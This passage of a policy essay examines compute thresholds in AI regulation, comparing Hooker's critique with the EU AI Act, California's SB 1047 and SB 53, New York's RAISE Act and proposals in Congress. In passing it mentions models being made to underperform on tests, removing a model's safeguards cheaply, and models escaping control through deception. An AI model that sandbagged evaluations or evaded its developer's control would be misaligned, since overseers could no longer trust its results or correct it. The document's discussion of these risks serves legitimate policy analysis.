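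Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method exists, but they consider the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. That argument works for errors of 20 or 50 percent, but not for the fifteenfold difference in the example above. Outsiders also find it hard to check a developer's figure. When Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it thought 22 models were below 10²⁵ but could not rule out that they were above it. These problems are reasons to define the measure properly, and Cohere itself says the uncertainty over combined models is "not an insurmountable issue".

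### Choosing a number

Hooker's fourth objection is that nobody can say where to set the threshold. Scaling laws predict only a model's average error, but regulators want to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such abilities don't reliably follow average error. Some improve irregularly, and others seem to appear suddenly. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires paying to train a model. Lawmakers need predictions several orders of magnitude beyond that data, where small errors grow large.

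Hooker notes an exception in code generation, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Heim and Koessler add that some sudden jumps may come from how researchers score a test. If only an exactly correct answer counts, gradual progress can go unseen in the scores until a model gets the whole answer right. Neither point lets a regulator forecast when a particular danger will arrive.

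Hooker writes that no policy has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. But her laboratory's own primer quotes the European Commission's explanation that its threshold roughly matched the most advanced models of the time, and that people did not yet understand the abilities of models above it well enough. On this account, the threshold marks the limit of experience rather than the exact point where danger begins. Heim and Koessler interpret both the EU and US thresholds this way. The leading models in 2024 had taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train, so the EU chose to cover the existing frontier and the United States chose to cover only later models.

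Hooker's evidence then supports testing the largest models, since unpredictable abilities are a good reason to examine any model bigger than those already tested. But once evaluators have studied dozens of models trained with 10²⁵ operations, that reason no longer applies to models of that size, and a threshold fixed there needs another defence.

The US order set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins. Hooker argues that one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without presenting a clearly greater risk than earlier models. Developers could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of their training data. Heim and Koessler share some of her doubts. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more people can build them, and researchers know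 little about how their abilities scale.

A high threshold, by contrast, can miss risky models. The protein model ESM3 took 10²⁴ operations to train, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold but ten times the American one for biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still place the model in its highest-risk class on grounds other than compute.

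### Thresholds that move

Hooker's main remedy is a dynamic threshold, under which regulators would rank each year's models and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. She cites precedents such as the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so rises with incomes. She argues that fixed limits work for birth weight or blood alcohol because these measurements form stable, roughly bell-shaped distributions, whereas training compute is very unevenly distributed and changes quickly. Cohere gives a better reason, that successful fixed limits rest on a well-established link between the measurement and the harm.

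A percentage threshold also depends on how many models are counted. The top 5 percent of 200 models is 10 models, and the top 5 percent of 2,000 is 100. Adding many small hobby models would therefore bring more large models under scrutiny, even if the large ones had not changed. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ operations, but only 156 were "notable" by criteria such as citations, cost and use. The top 5 percent is 16 models on the first count and 8 on the second. Regulators would also have to decide whether each modified version of a model counts separately, which is the same problem of definition that Hooker finds in FLOP.

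Fixed thresholds have a different problem with numbers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected total spending on compute and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They also tested a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far:

| Rule | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations, total by the end of 2028 | 165 models | 103–306 |
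| More than 10²⁶ operations, total by the end of 2028 | 81 models | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 models | 6–35 |

About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations when they wrote. Their figures support Hooker's claim that a fixed threshold will need repeated revision, but they are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because some models will never be sold there and the Commission can change the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* had argued in 2024 that an unchanged threshold would eventually cover much of the industry, but that if lawmakers kept raising it, smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities while staying below it.

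Tying the threshold to the largest run keeps the workload steady but gives one company influence over everyone else's duties. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of one-tenth of that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵, above Epoch AI's rough estimates for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10²⁵). Grok-3 would have exempted two strong competitors from scrutiny without making either safer. Covering a fixed number of the models with the most training compute would avoid both this problem and the dependence on a total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* already defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they are released.

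Hooker proposes ranking models by an index that combines compute with tests of the specific risks that worry a government and perhaps a measure of general performance. Such an index could catch a small but dangerous model, but someone would have to test every model before deciding which ones need testing. Transformer argues that this would be ruinous for start-ups and would waste effort on thousands of harmless models. Developers can also deliberately make a model do badly on a test. And they can't know a model's score before they train it, although a government may want the first security measures in place by then.

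A less burdensome arrangement would keep compute as one trigger for closer scrutiny and add others, such as high scores on inexpensive public tests or a large number of users. Heim and Koessler favour such combinations if compute becomes less informative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

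Hooker's two other remedies are a standard method for reporting FLOP and openness about which risks a threshold is meant to address. Defenders of thresholds have no reason to resist either. Transformer's essay follows the second by limiting the case for thresholds to abilities that models may soon acquire, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack. It says compute is the wrong test for racial bias or sexual images made without consent.

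## What lawmakers did with compute thresholds

Hooker's paper, published in July 2024, came too late to influence President Biden's executive order or the European Union's AI Act. It could have influenced California's SB 1047, which the legislature was still amending that August, and two measures that followed in 2025, SB 1047's successor, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. All five use a threshold number of computing operations to determine which models or developers they cover.

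| Measure | Threshold | Duties above it | Other tests | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | None | Secretary of Commerce | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
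| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10²⁶ operations | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can add models below the threshold | European Commission | In force, with these duties applying since August 2025 |
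| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Revenue above $500 million | Legislature | Signed, and takes effect in January 2027 |

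### The executive order and the California veto

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, calls Biden's order the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The order's numbers were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them with a technical definition and keep it up to date. The order listed the dangers it was meant to address: models that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception.

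The order also required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical speed, so the government would have known of any single site that could train a covered model in about a month. Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers were learning to spread training over several sites, none of which might be large enough to report.

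SB 1047, as passed by the legislature, would have applied only to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. Harned, who wrote while the bill was pending, presents the two tests as alternatives. The cost test would have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the price of computing halved, it would buy 2.9 × 10²⁶. None of the other four measures has a threshold that adjusts in this way.

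In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by size and cost. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. This is close to Hooker's argument that compute does not measure danger, but he does not cite her, and many opponents of the bill had made the same point that summer. It is also an odd reason for a veto, because if small models can be dangerous, the law should be extended to cover them, and rejecting it leaves both kinds unregulated.

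A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but much lighter duties. Developers mostly have to publish and report information, and the law doesn't require audits or shutdown controls. This suggests that SB 1047 was vetoed more because of what it required of developers than because of how it selected them.

### The EU's other criteria

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

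The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences
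- results on tests of ability, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

This list resembles the index that Hooker proposed, although the EU adopted it before her paper appeared. The list has no weights or passing score, so the Commission can respond to unforeseen dangers, but a developer can't predict whether its model will be designated.

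The power to designate is useful against a loophole that Harned describes. A company could train a very large model outside the EU, never sell it there, and use it to teach a smaller one for the European market. The Act counts the compute spent on producing synthetic training data, but that would rarely be enough to close the gap. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token:

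2 × (400 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations

Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes another 7 × 10²³ operations, which brings the total to 1.5 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth of the threshold. The Act's examples of compute that counts toward the threshold do not include the teacher's own training, so the Commission would probably have to designate the student based on its abilities.

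Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks to it. It makes both kinds of change through delegated acts, which do not need a new law but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act sets no timetable or formula for changing the threshold, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

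### Which operations count, and whose

Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, as the law-journal article notes. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 come closest to the standard method that Hooker asked for. Under the guidelines, developers count compute that contributes to the finished model's abilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and producing synthetic data. They can either calculate the number of operations from the model's design or multiply the chips' speed by the time they were in use. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent.

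That margin is far smaller than the fifteenfold difference between the two counts for the invented mixture-of-experts model in the previous section. The chip-based method also supports the lower count, because idle parameters use no chip time. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. The Commission will normally treat a model above it as general-purpose if the model produces text, speech, images or video. The developer must then provide documentation and have a copyright policy, but the safety duties apply only to the largest models.

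The guidelines also give a provider's duties to a company that modifies someone else's model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model in the strictest class.

California's two bills treated modified models differently. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Under SB 53, the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward a model's total, along with the original training. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model.

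Suppose a company modifies an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using another 5 × 10²⁵ operations and spending about $35 million. SB 1047 would have made the company responsible for a new covered model. The EU guidelines would not make it responsible for a new model, because the modification used only a sixth of the original compute, and neither would SB 53. If the original model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and the modification 10²⁵, the company would be responsible under the EU guidelines but not under SB 1047 or SB 53.

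All three rules spare small companies that adapt a model for lawyers or doctors. But the rules are poor at identifying dangerous modifications, because removing a model's safeguards or teaching it to use tools takes very little compute. Toolformer, for example, would not have come near any of these limits.

These rules also don't settle how to treat several models working together. The AI Act and SB 53 both apply their thresholds to one model at a time. Harned describes a system of six openly available models, each trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, that beat GPT-4o on an automated test of conversation. He found it unclear how the thresholds would apply to such a system.

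### The California report and the state laws

In the month of his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on regulating advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It compares thresholds that could be based on the developer, the model's cost (including compute), the model's abilities, or its effect on the public. It recommends that lawmakers start with whichever matches their aim, so a law against misuse would use a threshold based on dangerous abilities, and a law meant to protect start-ups might use one based on revenue.

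It then gives three practical questions to ask about any measure:

- When can a developer know the result? Compute can be estimated before training, test scores exist only after it, and the number of users only after release.
- How hard is it to measure, and do people agree on the method?
- Can an outsider check it? Without such a check, developers may simply conclude that a law does not apply to them, as many companies did under an earlier AI rule in New York.

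Compute does well on the first question and fairly well on the others, so the report calls it possibly the most attractive of the cost measures. But the report concludes that cost-level thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", and gives five reasons. Models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms quickly make a fixed threshold outdated. Compute can't be used to predict how people will distribute and use a model. Developers are moving computation from training to use. Distillation and synthetic data make the accounting harder. The report recommends that lawmakers who do use compute treat it as an easy first filter.

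The report cites Hooker's paper twice, once for the weak link between compute and risk and once for the recommendation to use compute as a filter. The second citation appears beside one to Heim and Koessler, who defended thresholds. In public comments on the draft, some people wanted a stronger rejection of compute thresholds and others thought them necessary, but everyone who addressed them acknowledged serious flaws. The final version strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on compute.

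The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention the working group that wrote the report, and one section of the law follows the report's advice closely. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider the report's three practical questions: whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Hooker may have influenced the law indirectly through the report, but those questions are the report's own, and lawmakers kept the kind of fixed number she criticised.

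SB 53's second test, yearly revenue, departs from the report. The report warned against judging developers by ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential and risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Under SB 53, a developer above 10²⁶ operations but with no more than $500 million in yearly revenue has to report on its models and on safety incidents, but does not have to publish a safety framework. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

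The case for a revenue test comes mainly from investors. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, two members of a16z, a venture capital firm that owns shares in many AI start-ups, argue that revenue shows when a company can afford lawyers. One of them, Guido Appenzeller, calls any fixed compute number "a time bomb" because a single chip will eventually be able to reach it. But large companies will exceed a fixed number long before hobbyists do. At the speed he gives for a leading chip, 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, one chip would take almost 800 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Even after another thousandfold improvement, it would take more than nine months. His thousandfold figure for the past decade is also generous, since it appears to compare low-precision arithmetic on the new chip with more precise arithmetic on the old ones.

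New York's legislature first set thresholds based on spending, and the bill that a16z discusses covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on training one frontier model and more than $100 million on training all of them. Appenzeller objected that a start-up building on an open-weight model may have no way of knowing how much the original model cost to train. Before signing the RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments that replaced the spending tests with California's combination of compute and revenue. Illinois has since passed its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

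### How the laws compare with Hooker's requests

| Hooker's request | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A well-defined count of operations | The Commission's guidelines, and SB 53's inclusion of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A method shared between countries, and a rule for systems made of several models |
| Several criteria | Annex XIII of the AI Act | A published score or set of weights |
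| A threshold that adjusts | Article 51(3) of the AI Act | A threshold tied to each year's models |
| Stated risks | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | A reason why 10²⁶ operations marks the start of those risks |

Europe and the United States differ most on the second request. Hooker wanted extra criteria partly to catch small models that are dangerous, and Europe's Annex XIII can do that. In California and New York, the revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute test, so it reduces the number of companies with the heavier duties but can't bring in a model that the compute test missed. It protects start-ups, as intended, but doesn't address Hooker's concern or the one in Newsom's veto message.

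California's SB 53 is the most specific about risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The EU's definition is much broader and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society. California's short list suits a compute threshold better because it covers only dangers that depend on advanced abilities.

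Regulators who raise a threshold to keep up with spending risk missing capable models below it, and that risk could grow quickly. Researchers cited in the law-journal article estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, compute needs would halve four times in three years, so a model trained then with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations would match one that needs 10²⁶ today. Ranking each year's models, as Hooker proposed, would not solve this problem, because a model outside the top group may still be more capable than any that regulators examined a few years earlier.

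### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a replacement for Biden's order by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers different duties depending on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

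Three proposals were under discussion by December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

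The choice of threshold matters more for these proposals than for SB 53. A company that SB 53 covers unnecessarily has to publish some documents, whereas under MONITOR it would have to wait for permission to release its product. If such a law selected models by compute alone, Hooker's first objection would fully apply. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, it described the bill's targets only as frontier models and gave no numerical threshold. Jacobs said the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes".

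In October, the investor David Sacks, whom Trump had appointed as an AI adviser, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). About 30 models had passed that threshold by 2025, so it no longer separated the most advanced models from the rest. Sacks's prediction depends on whether the bill has a second test, such as revenue, and whether a regulator could raise the threshold.

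The SAFE AI Act could also give compute a new role. According to Hashim and colleagues, a federal AI centre could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs and among the easiest to measure. Earlier thresholds determined which developers had to report or run tests, but did not cap how much compute they could use. A limit on inputs could do so. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a rough first filter would not justify such a limit, because no later test would correct the limit's mistakes.
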